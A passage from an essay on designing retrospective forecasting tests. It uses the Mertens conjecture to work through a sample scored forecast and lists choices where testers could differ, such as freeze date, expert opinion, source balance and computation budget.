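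The Mertens conjecture is also a poor choice for a scored sample if the tester picks it because it is a standard example of a conjecture that failed despite extensive numerical support. A set of questions chosen for that reason would reward anyone who distrusts numerical evidence.

Someone who was right about whether the conjecture was true could still have forecast its status badly. After reading te Riele's preprint, a forecaster might have given probabilities of 0.01 that it would be proved by the end of 1990, 0.14 that it would be refuted and 0.85 that it would still be open. Te Riele, who had doubted that computers could disprove it yet, co-authored the disproof in 1985. The forecast therefore scores 0.0001 + 0.7396 + 0.7225, or about 1.46, where 2 is the worst possible score.

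### Where careful reconstructors could differ

1. *The freeze date.* At the end of 1940, before Ingham's paper, 0.8 might have been a sensible forecast. At the end of 1980 it ignores the best argument available. A tester who knows the history can make the question easy or hard by choosing the date.

2. *Expert opinion.* te Riele's remark was public, so it belongs in the corpus. But it lets a predictor do well without judging the mathematics. One tester might keep it, while another might run the test both with and without it and report the two scores.

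3. *The precedents.* Haselgrove's paper concerns a different conjecture. Including it is defensible because Ingham had treated the two together in 1942, but a tester with a strict rule about subject matter could leave it out. Littlewood's result is a harder case, since many readers in 1980 would have known it without seeing it as evidence about M(x).

4. *The balance of the list.* Most of the papers after 1940 argue against the conjecture or weaken the case for it. A tester could give equal space to the calculations in its favour, including Masao Yorinaga's from 1979, or keep the proportions of the published literature.

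5. *Stieltjes's claim.* One tester might present it as a respected mathematician's report of a proof. Another might stress that nobody had seen the proof in 95 years. Giving the predictor the letters and leaving out any summary avoids part of this problem, but the tester still has to decide whether to mention that no proof had appeared.

6. *Unpublished work.* Odlyzko had been working on the conjecture since about 1975. A reconstruction of the public record leaves out his private notes, while a reconstruction of what he knew would include any that survive.

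7. *The computation budget.* A predictor with several hundred hours on a 1980 computer could repeat te Riele's calculation and perhaps reach 0.9. If it invented its own lattice algorithm, one tester might count the disproof as legitimate work within the budget. Another might exclude it, especially if the predictor was a current model that had read about the algorithm in training.
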